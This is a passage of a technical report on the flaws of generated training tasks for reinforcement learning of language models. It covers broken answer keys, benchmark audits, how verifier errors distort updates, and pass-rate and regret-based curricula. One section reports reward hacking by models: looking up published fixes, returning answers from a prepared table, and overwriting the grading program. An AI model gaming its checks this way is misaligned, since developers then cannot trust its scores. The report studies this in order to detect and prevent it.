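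A false statement can still be useful, because its negation is a true statement that a solver can learn to prove. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) uses a language model to filter out incorrect statements and adds their negations to the training data.

Contradictory conditions are harder to catch because anything follows from a contradiction, so the statement may have an easy proof. A prover can expose the problem by deriving the opposite conclusion from the same conditions. If it can prove neither the statement nor its negation, the statement is usually too hard for the prover, though in rare cases the axioms don't settle the question.

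### Agreement between reference solvers

Where no program or proof can confirm an answer, developers can give the task to several reference solvers and keep the task if their answers agree. Suppose two solvers each get 80% of tasks right, make errors independently, and spread their errors evenly over the same ten wrong answers. They would agree on 64.4% of tasks, and 99.4% of the agreed answers would be right.

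On harder tasks, where each solver is right 10% of the time, the solvers agree on 9.1% of tasks, and only 11% of the agreed answers are right. The filter then loses 99% of the sound tasks, and most of the tasks it keeps have a wrong answer key.

Real solvers don't make errors independently, especially if they are copies of one model or were trained on similar data. If two solvers both fail to carry the same digit, they will agree on the wrong answer. Training a solver on its own majority answer has the same weakness.

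### Detecting questions that have no answer

Language models can also check a question directly for missing facts, contradictions and ambiguity. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 2,147 model-written mathematics questions. Experts labelled the questions and found 848 of them faulty. Of these, 300 contained contradictions, 171 had an impossible condition, such as a negative area, and 115 lacked necessary information. The rest had language errors or stray instructions.

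Their filter splits a question into individual conditions and a goal. It checks the wording, then each condition on its own, then whether any conditions conflict, and finally whether they are enough to reach the goal. On this test set, its F1 score was 15 percentage points higher than that of simply asking a model whether the question was correct. F1 combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives found). Majority voting over repeated checks raised precision to as much as 90%.

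The test set also gives a rough idea of how often a model is wrong when it is simply asked about a question and calls it faulty. To collect enough faulty questions, Shen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, judge the questions, and aimed for three that it called faulty for every one it called sound. The experts later found that 60.5% of the final set was sound. If the final set kept the three-to-one ratio, at least 47% of the questions that the model had called faulty were sound.

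Research-level questions are harder to check. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 99 questions that mathematicians had submitted to a benchmark and reviewers had rejected as ill-posed. A model scored a point only if it identified the flaw. GLM-5 did best, at 49.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 43.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.6%. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may do better.

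Skill at solving problems did not make a model good at detecting flawed ones. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 56% of the benchmark's easier problems but identified only 2.7% of the flawed ones. Using larger Qwen3 models and longer reasoning improved results on the hard problems but did not help as much on the flawed ones. A strong reference solver may therefore confidently answer a question that has no valid answer.

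GLM-5 found 73.7% of the flaws at least once in three attempts. A filter could reject any question flagged at least once, but repeated checks also give more chances for a false alarm. A filter that rejects everything would get a perfect score on faulty questions alone, so measuring false alarms requires sound questions that closely resemble the faulty ones. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) pairs impossible calculations, such as 84 divided by zero, with possible ones of the same form. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes language puzzles unsolvable by deleting one example, so each unsolvable puzzle has a solvable original.

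Models notice some gaps in a problem more easily than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. A good response asks for the missing fact, gives an answer that depends on it, or declines to answer. Several models scored relatively well when a number was missing, as in Task D, but still had difficulty when a qualifying phrase was changed.

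Ambiguity can also make a task look harder than it is. When *InfoSynth* (2026) reworded its generated programming problems to settle ambiguous edge cases, most models' accuracy rose by 5 to 15%.

### The five tasks

The table shows what each filter would do with the five example tasks.

| Task | Running the code | Solution first | Hidden document | Formal proof | Two solvers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
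| A: algebra | passes | passes | passes | passes if the prover can solve it | passes if both can solve it |
| B: coin flip | passes half the time if it avoids the ban | almost always fails | passes if the document reports a flip | fails | passes about half the time |
| C: hash puzzle | passes | passes if a stored answer is enough | passes | passes | fails |
| D: missing fact | passes | fails unless the checkers assume a dozen | passes | fails if the translation is faithful | fails unless both assume a dozen |
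| E: wrong key | gets a correct key | fails | passes if the document contains the error | fails | fails unless both make the same mistake |

A faithful translation of Task D into Lean would be the statement that 6t − 20 = 52 for every number of rolls t in a tray. Ten rolls per tray is a counterexample, so the negation can be proved. But a translator that assumes twelve without flagging it would produce a true statement and hide the fault.

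Task C meets every validity requirement. Its program always gives the same output, and the generator can formally prove that an answer exists by supplying the input it started from. But the solver still fails every rollout, so it learns nothing from the task.

Besides checking validity, *BenchEvolver* requires its reference solution to compute the answer from the test input within six seconds. A program can't do this for a hash puzzle unless it has the answer stored. Two reference solvers also fail if they have to find the hashed input. Either method removes Task C, because both test whether the answer can be found.

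### Sound tasks that nobody can confirm

Requiring someone to find the answer also removes sound problems that are too hard for the available solvers. The main part of the *Soohak* benchmark contains 340 research-level problems. Each came with a complete solution, and two people reviewed the submissions. For 124 of the problems, no tested model found the answer, so a filter that required one of these models to confirm it would have discarded more than a third of the set. The share would be smaller in an ordinary collection, because most of these problems were included only after several large open-weight models had failed to solve them.

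A filter may also reject a problem that the solver has answered correctly. *InfoSynth* discards problems for which the model can't produce working tests, including some where the model derives a correct symbolic solution but can't turn it into numerical test cases.

Loosening the filter lets Task C back in, so developers must choose which mistake to accept. For training, *BenchEvolver* keeps only problems that the solver gets right at least once. For its benchmark, it drops problems with a combined success rate below 5% because they may be degenerate. Both rules exclude hash puzzles, but they also exclude any sound problem of similar difficulty.

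A disagreement can instead prompt a closer look. When models' solutions differed from the problem authors' solutions, Son and colleagues had the reviewers examine both and ask the authors for clarification. They corrected 87 problems that a strict filter might have discarded. Two people can review about 1,100 problems this way, but not everything a generator produces.

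## Audits of broken tasks and what they do to training

Some broken tasks get past filters, and many collections now in use were only lightly filtered. People and models have since inspected such tasks one by one. The largest audits cover programming tasks from GitHub, a site where developers report bugs and publish fixes. The person who wrote a task's hidden tests usually already had one particular fix, so the tests can require details that are missing from the bug report.

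### Auditing SWE-Gym check by check

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks. They set aside duplicates, tasks that did not run properly and tasks with misleading descriptions, and examined the tests of 2,001 others.

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed the tests that the original code fails and a fix must pass. They rated each assertion (a single condition inside a test) on whether a correct fix could fail it, without knowing how often any solver had passed the task. If either model had doubts, each wrote a "witness", a fix that follows the bug report but differs from the reference fix in the doubtful detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed if a witness failed the tests and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the report. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the ratings conflicted or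 were unsure, the models also reviewed each other's witnesses and debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

The audit found flaws in 1,091 tasks, or 55%. About half of them required behaviour that the report doesn't specify. Unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Running the witness proves that it fails the tests, but a model judges whether it is a correct fix. Two of the researchers therefore checked 45 of the doubted assertions without seeing the model's verdicts. For 33 of them, both researchers agreed that neither the report nor the code settled what the assertion required. Those 33 were all eight from tasks the solver had never passed and 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes passed. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, mainly because of the easier tasks.

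The repairs provide more direct evidence. Where possible, the models added the missing requirement to the bug report without giving away the solution. On repaired tasks measured before and after, a 9-billion-parameter solver passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight. On unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again, the average change was zero.

In the training sample, 74% of the tasks this solver never passed were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes passed.

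The researchers also looked for the opposite error, in which wrong fixes pass the tests. They counted a fix as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. By this strict standard, 26% of 1,854 passing fixes were wrong. These wrong fixes were common at every level of difficulty, unlike the tests that reject correct fixes.

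### Rates among hard tasks and rates for a whole set

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 similar tasks, which OpenAI published in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that require one particular implementation or check for something the description omits. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix that gives the function any other name fails.

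The 59.4% rate comes from an audit of 138 tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The audit found 82 broken tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. It did not cover the other 362 tasks, so the rate for the full set is probably above 16.4%, but nothing in the audit suggests that it is close to 59.4%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). A review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the full set is broken, which assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are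 sound.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, these models must have passed some of them, because solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the required detail.

### How each error changes the pass rate and the update

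A verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Let r be the probability that it rejects a right attempt and a the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A solver whose true pass rate is p then has

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p

Three quite different tasks can therefore have an observed pass rate of one in eight.

| True pass rate | Right attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted | Observed pass rate |
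|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | none | none | 1/8 |
| 5/8 | 4 in 5 | none | 1/8 |
| 0 | none | 1 in 8 | 1/8 |

The first row could be Task A, the algebra problem. In the second row the solver has nearly mastered the task, and in the third it can't do it at all.

The effect on training follows from the GRPO formula, which compares each reward with the group's average. Take a group of eight rollouts in which two are right and six are wrong. These are the advantages with a perfect verifier and with a single error:

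| Verifier | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73 | | | −0.58 |
| Rejects one right attempt | +2.65 | −0.38 | | −0.38 |
| Accepts one wrong attempt | +1.29 | | +1.29 | −0.77 |

When one of two right attempts is falsely rejected, training pushes it down but pushes the other up even more strongly. A wrong attempt that is falsely accepted gets the same push up as the right ones. The effect is worst when no attempt is right, because a single wrong attempt that passes then gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

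On average, a right attempt earns 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference, J = 1 − a − r, determines what the solver learns if the verifier's errors depend only on whether an attempt is right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the solver still learns when J is positive, but more slowly. When J is zero, as in Task B, the coin flip, it learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A verifier that rejects 20% of right attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7, so training takes roughly 1.4 times as long, ignoring the division by the standard deviation.

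False rejections and false acceptances aren't equally harmful, even when J is the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites code-generation experiments at J = 0.3. The solver scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 with a correct verifier.

The correct answer to Task E is 18 but its key is 16, so the verifier's errors depend on the answer given. It rejects every 18 and accepts every 16. Suppose that in eight attempts the solver answers 18 five times, 16 once and something else twice. The observed pass rate is one in eight, the same as Task A's. The single 16 gets an advantage of +2.65 and each 18 gets −0.38. With the right key, each 18 would get +0.77 and the 16 would get −1.29, so the wrong key trains the solver away from the correct answer and toward 16.

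If the solver shares the key's mistake and answers 16 six times and 18 twice, its observed pass rate is 75%, but its true pass rate is 25%. Each correct answer of 18 gets an advantage of −1.73. If training continues until the solver always answers 16, the task looks fully mastered and produces no more updates. A solver that never answers 16 also gets no updates from the task.

### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

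A common filter drops every task that the solver never passes. Zhang and colleagues examined how this affects the flawed tasks in SWE-Gym. Of the 512 original tasks in their training sample, 142 were flawed. The solver had never passed 57 of these, so their groups were almost always all zeros and made up only 0.9% of the groups that produced an update. The other 85, which it sometimes passed, made up 19.5%. The filter would therefore remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the updates they produce.

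To see what these updates reward, the researchers removed the faulty assertions where they could and reran the tests. On 20 tasks that the solver sometimes passed, 30% of the failed attempts now succeeded. Just over half of the groups that had produced an update contained at least one such attempt, which training had penalized for failing a faulty check.

A task that looks unsolvable can still train the solver toward the wrong behavior on the rare attempt that succeeds. In one task, the bug report asks for one function's long results to be split into pages, but a hidden test requires the same for a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only because of the second function. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one rewarded.

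Zhang and colleagues then compared training sets of 512 tasks each. The original set had 77 never-solved tasks and 435 that the solver sometimes passed. The audited set had the same numbers of each and nearly the same average pass rate, so neither size nor difficulty should explain a difference in their results. For a filtered set, they replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with ones the solver sometimes passed. They trained the 9-billion-parameter solver three times on each set and tested it on software projects not used in training.

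| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |

Training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 points higher than training on the original set on SWE-bench Verified, and 2.7 points higher on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. Training on the filtered set produced the most groups with mixed results and the highest training reward, but no clear gain over the original.

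The results are somewhat uncertain because each set had only three runs. The scores of audited and original runs overlap on each benchmark, though every audited run beat every original run on the average of the two benchmarks. The filtered set's low average depends on one bad run. Without that run, its gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's but less than the audited set's. The original set was also better than raw SWE-Gym, because the researchers had already removed some known defects and reduced the share of never-solved tasks from 54% to 15%.

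The cause of the gain is less certain than the gain itself. The audited set has fewer faulty rewards, but its never-solved tasks are also more often solvable. Those tasks produced 6.9% of the updates in the audited set, compared with 2.6% in the original set. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also provides little evidence about repairing tasks, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired bug report.

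### Stricter tests

Audits can also make it harder for a wrong fix to pass the tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 21,099 tasks from three collections. They ran the tests on the original code and on the reference fix, and 17,861 tasks gave the expected results. An AI agent with access to the reference fix then wrote other fixes and tested them. On 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks, a plausible but wrong fix earned the full reward. The agent accepted 7,500 tasks, after rewriting 1,233 bug reports to state what the tests require.

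Liu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model did better on SWE-bench Verified when trained on tasks the agent had accepted than when trained on 7,500 it had rejected, at all five points where they compared the two. An ordinary collection mixes good and bad tasks, so cleaning it would probably help less.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the tests. Liu and colleagues added stricter tests to 4,889 of the tasks whose tests had accepted wrong fixes, then trained one model with the old tests and another with the stricter ones on otherwise identical tasks. The model with stricter tests scored 59.1% on new tasks after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. By step 250, the model with the old tests had apparently mastered 41% of its training tasks, compared with 29% for the model with stricter tests. It did worse on new tasks despite seeming to have learned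 more because some of its successes under the old tests were false.

Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit. They added 493 tests to 143 of their audited tasks, and reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points. But applying the new tests to fixes from the earlier training runs lowered reward by about as much, so the solver had barely changed its behaviour. Scores on the two benchmarks differed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

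Differences in coverage probably explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues changed about a quarter of their tasks, and the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong fixes in a sample. Liu and colleagues selected tasks whose tests were too loose and changed every task. Most of their comparisons rest on single runs, though, so the benefit they report needs confirmation.

In shorter programs, loose tests may do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the share of reward going to wrong answers did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi found that loose tests added 8.4 points to training reward but made a difference of only 0.2 points on held-out problems. Verifier errors become dangerous when the solver can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50, nearly every attempt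 earned a reward, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from and its true accuracy stalled.

Stricter tests can also introduce the opposite error by rejecting correct fixes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write tests to block wrong fixes, and 61.9% of these tests also rejected the reference fix. Running such tests on a fix known to be right before adding them can catch this error.

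### Why studies of wrong answer keys disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that studies of wrong rewards in RLVR disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of error.

The most favourable experiments use random errors. One study in the survey reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 0.2, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't explain.

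Wrong answer keys did more harm when Zhu and Kang took them from the model's own earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Average reward was 149% higher on the wrong keys, because the model could earn it by repeating its old mistakes. They also corrected 600 tasks in which the solver translates a question into a database query, and found human errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

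In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of Task E directly. In one condition, they replaced correct answer keys with strings the solver was unlikely ever to write. In the other, they replaced them with wrong answers the solver had just given. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems. Before training, its average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8%.

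| Share of wrong keys | Solver almost never gives the wrong answer | Solver gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Answer keys that the solver never matches mostly waste its attempts. Keys that match its mistakes do more damage, and at 90% they leave the solver worse than before training. At 50%, the difference between the two kinds of key is small.

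As a remedy, Yang and colleagues replace a key with the solver's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has stayed the most common. With half the keys wrong, this raised the averages to 44.9% and 41.9%. Their theoretical argument assumes that the solver starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer in the key. If the solver already gives 16 more often than the right answer on Task E, the method would not change the key.

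Random rewards, which ignore whether the answer is right, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations: the training method may amplify habits the model already has, stronger models may benefit for other reasons, or Qwen may have seen the test problems before. The last explanation has some support, because Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. A gain on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that wrong rewards are harmless.

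### Tasks that only cheating can pass

If a task cannot be passed honestly, any attempt that passes has cheated. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses this to measure cheating by giving coding models tests that contradict the task description. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that models exploit such conflicts. If one of eight attempts at such a task passed by cheating during training, it would get the maximum advantage of +2.65, and the pass rate of one in eight would make the task look hard but learnable.

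A model may also pass a nearly impossible task by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

Models sometimes look up the answer on ordinary tasks too. Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks in the usual setup, where the model can access the project's later history and the internet. It cheated in 19 attempts, mostly by finding the published fix in the project's history. After they blocked both routes, they found no cheating, and the model's success rate fell from 65% to 50%.

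Some cheating solutions have already entered training data. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts from a public dataset used to train an open coding model. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong rather than just different. One attempt checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. No person checked the reviewer's judgements. A second model reviewer agreed with most of them but judged more attempts wrong. Both reviewers judged 6.4% of attempts wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong.

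How often training teaches a solver to cheat depends on the model and on the other rewards available. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which solvers could overwrite the program that graded them. Early attempts failed and the solvers stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. One small model eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of problems. In a similar experiment, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

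## Pass rate as a measure of what can be learned

Developers most often pick training tasks by pass rate, because training already produces the rollouts needed to estimate it. They prefer tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and the standard score is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The reasoning behind this score holds for tasks on which a good enough solver would always succeed, but not for tasks whose outcome is partly random.

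### Deriving the score

Suppose a rollout earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average reward is p, so a success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it:

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is zero if the solver always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is one half. GRPO already weights tasks in a similar way, since Bay and Yearick's multiplier √(k(G − k))/G is the square root of this variance estimated from one group.

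The formula can also be read as the solver's chance p of producing a success to learn from, multiplied by 1 − p, the most its pass rate can rise.

Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made this exact for a very simple solver. In each of their tasks, the solver chooses between two actions. One action never succeeds, and the other succeeds with probability p*, which is therefore the best achievable pass rate. If the solver chooses the good action with probability q, its pass rate is p = qp*. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that here changes the solver only after a success. Each success moves the solver's parameters towards their ideal values by 2η(1 − q), where η is the learning rate. The step shrinks as q grows, because a solver that already favours the good action has less to change. Successes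 occur with probability p, so

expected progress = 2ηp(1 − q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p*)

If p* is 1 for every task, this is p(1 − p) times a constant, and the task with the highest score gives the most expected progress in the next step. Tzannetos and colleagues also justify the rule for a second, more abstract solver.

Both arguments assume that practice on one task doesn't affect any other. But developers train language models on generated tasks because they hope that practice on one algebra problem will help with the next. The proof doesn't include that benefit, and it covers only one step ahead.

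### What happens when the best solver still fails

Tzannetos and colleagues propose the score p(p* − p), which equals p(1 − p) only when a perfect solver would always succeed. The table compares the two scores on the five example tasks, for a solver that never assumes a dozen rolls per tray in Task D and answers 16 in one of eight attempts at Task E.

| Task | p | p* | p(1 − p) | p(p* − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
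| A: algebra | 1/8 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B: coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C: hash puzzle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: missing fact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E: wrong key | 1/8 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so the solver cannot improve at Task B, and the original score is zero. The simplified score gives the task 0.25, the highest possible value and more than twice the algebra problem's 0.11.

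Developers use the simplified score because they rarely know p*. If they knew it, they could detect the coin flip but not the wrong answer key in Task E. A solver can reach a pass rate of 1 on Task E by always answering 16, so both formulas score it the same as a sound algebra task.

### Regret and why it should exclude impossible tasks

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds dealt with unsolvable tasks before language-model developers did. In their field, unsupervised environment design, a generator builds mazes or obstacle courses and a solver trains on them. A generator rewarded when the solver fails tends to build mazes with no route to the goal.

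In theory, regret removes that incentive. It is the best achievable score minus the solver's score, or p* − p when each attempt either succeeds or fails. No solver can reach a walled-off goal, so the best score and the regret are both zero. Regret is also zero for a maze the solver has mastered. A generator that maximises regret should therefore build solvable mazes that the solver has not yet mastered.

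Regret rules out tasks without a solution, but not tasks whose solution nobody can find, such as the hash puzzle in Task C. A solver that had the answer stored would succeed, so p* is 1 and the regret is also 1, the highest possible. Ruling out such tasks requires comparing against the best solver that a realistic amount of training could produce.

Regret is also hard to compute in practice because it requires the best policy for every maze. Some methods train a second solver and use the gap between the two solvers' scores. The most common approximations instead use a value network, which predicts at each moment how much more reward the solver will collect. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the solver's highest score so far on a maze and subtracts the network's predictions. Positive value loss averages how much better attempts go than the network predicted, counting any shortfall as zero.

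### Testing the approximations

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined whether these approximations find mazes that the solver can still learn from. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot with a laser range sensor must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They collected 2,500 random maps, spread evenly over ten ranges of a trained solver's pass rate, from 0 to 1. They then ran the solver on the maps again and compared the approximations with p(1 − p), which they call learnability.

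Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with the pass rate itself. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but its scores varied so much that maps the solver had already mastered ranked alongside half-learned ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the value network. The robot sees only its surroundings, so its eventual reward is hard to predict, and prediction errors directly affect the scores.

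As a result, much of the training under existing methods used levels from which solvers had little left to learn. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores high-scoring random levels and trains on them repeatedly, and ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels. The average p(1 − p) of the stored levels was only 0.01 to 0.02. Solvers passed about 85% of attempts on PLR's stored levels and about 95% on ACCEL's.

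As an alternative, Rutherford and colleagues proposed Sampling For Learnability. With its default settings, the method generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current solver on each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the solver's pass rate on the level. The solver then trains for 50 updates on an equal mixture of these levels and new random ones before the method selects a new set. The levels it selected had a pass rate of about one half.

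To compare the resulting solvers, the researchers generated 10,000 random solvable maps and gave each solver ten attempts at each map. They then reran each solver on the maps where it did worst, because the first run would have exaggerated how badly it did. Averaged over all 10,000 maps, the methods performed similarly in the single-robot version of JaxNav. On the worst maps, Sampling For Learnability was clearly better than PLR, ACCEL and plain random maps. With four robots, the older methods did no better than random maps, and the new method beat them all. It also did best on the worst cases in Minigrid, a standard set of simple mazes.

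Only one competitor matched it in single-robot JaxNav. That method ranked maps by 1 − p and chose only from maps known to be solvable, where 1 − p is close to true regret. The same method did badly when it could choose from all maps, because every impossible map gets the top score of 1. The theory of regret was therefore sound in this setting, and the problem was in the approximations.

Later work supports that reading. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) used a new training method that works with different scores. In Minigrid, where they could calculate regret exactly, regret produced the most robust solvers. They could not calculate it in the more varied XLand-Minigrid, where p(1 − p) gave the best results.

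These experiments couldn't reveal the problem with the coin flip, because Rutherford and colleagues considered only worlds in which the same actions always have the same result. A pass rate between 0 and 1 therefore came from the solver's varying choices, and a better solver could always improve it. A developer who applies the score to generated text problems can't assume that a better solver could improve the pass rate.

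The score also needs adjusting when attempts can earn partial credit. The variance of the reward is the natural substitute for p(1 − p), but Monette and colleagues found that it was high on some levels where the solver did very poorly. They multiplied the standard deviation by a bell curve centred on the average score across all levels, which favours levels of medium difficulty.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

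Even exact regret can lead a generator to tasks from which the solver can learn nothing more. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of the left or right arm, and the solver can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and loses 1 for choosing wrongly.

The best policy always turns left in the left-hand version and right in the right-hand version, earning 1 in each. A solver that can't tell the two apart does best by choosing at random, which earns 0 on average, so its regret on each version stays at 1 however long it trains. The other mazes in the example give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up building only T-mazes, half of them left-handed and half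 right-handed, although the solver could still improve on the other mazes.

The T-maze is equivalent to a coin flip made before the task begins. In Task B, the verifier flips a new coin for every attempt, so the best pass rate is one half and the regret is zero. When a random program passes *Absolute Zero*'s filter, the answer key records a single past flip. A solver can memorise it, so the best pass rate is 1 and a solver that guesses has a regret of one half. With identical wording, a solver that guesses can therefore have zero regret or a regret that more guessing never reduces, depending on when the coin was flipped.

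Beukman and colleagues designed ReMiDi to get past such tasks. The method fixes the solver's behaviour in the situations that arise on the highest-regret levels, removes those levels from the generator's choices, and repeats this on the rest. In small test worlds with a lot of irreducible regret, solvers kept learning under ReMiDi after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues return to the problem of impossible tasks. They argue that both older approximations favour mastered levels by design. Positive value loss rewards attempts that go better than expected, and Maximum Monte Carlo gives a high score only after at least one good attempt. Their method, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far an attempt falls short of the predicted reward. If the value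 network predicts a reward of 0.8 at some point in an attempt that then fails, a better solver could probably have earned about 0.8 from there, so the shortfall counts as regret.

A value network can also overestimate the return from an impossible maze, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the solver has never solved the level. This would remove the hash puzzle, but also every sound problem the solver hasn't yet solved, such as the 147 competition problems in Zhu and Han's study.

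Mead and colleagues tested the method on mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way, so the solver must first fetch a key. Few random mazes need the key, and those are the hardest to learn. PLR did extremely poorly there with either older approximation and much better with the new one. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly. The researchers suggest that the final outcome of an attempt contains too little information when a small group of tasks requires an extra skill.

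The new approximation also assumes a world without randomness. On a coin flip, an accurate value network would predict 0.5 beforehand, and every lost flip would look like a missed opportunity.

### Target pass rates for language models

Developers of language models usually set a band of acceptable pass rates rather than computing regret. The bands in recent work differ considerably. Wolf and colleagues count a task as useful if the solver succeeds in one to three of eight attempts. *DAPO* accepts any group of attempts that includes both successes and failures. Other systems reward the generator most for a particular pass rate, and one of them has been tested with several targets.

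*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks meant to lead a solver towards specific hard problems. It starts with 601 programming problems and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. After repeated training runs, 146 problems remained that no version of the model had solved in 100 attempts. For each of these "goalposts", the generator writes an easier variant and then, without seeing the goalpost again, a harder version of that variant. The solver attempts each new task ten times. An easier variant must have a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7, and a harder version must have a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5.

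The generator's reward is a version of p(1 − p) with a movable peak:

reward = [ (p/a) × ((1 − p)/(1 − a))^((1 − a)/a) ]^b

Here a is the target pass rate and b controls how sharply the reward falls on either side. Setting a to 0.5 and b to 1 gives 4p(1 − p), which is the usual score rescaled to a maximum of 1. The easier variants use a = 0.5 and b = 5. The harder variants use a = 0.1 and b = 1, so a task with a pass rate of 0.1 earns the full reward, one at 0.3 earns 0.31, and one at 0.5 earns 0.03.

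Jana and colleagues compared this two-step method with versions that generate a single task for each goalpost and have only one target. They tested all of them on later problems from the same benchmark.

| Target pass rate | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts | Goalposts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
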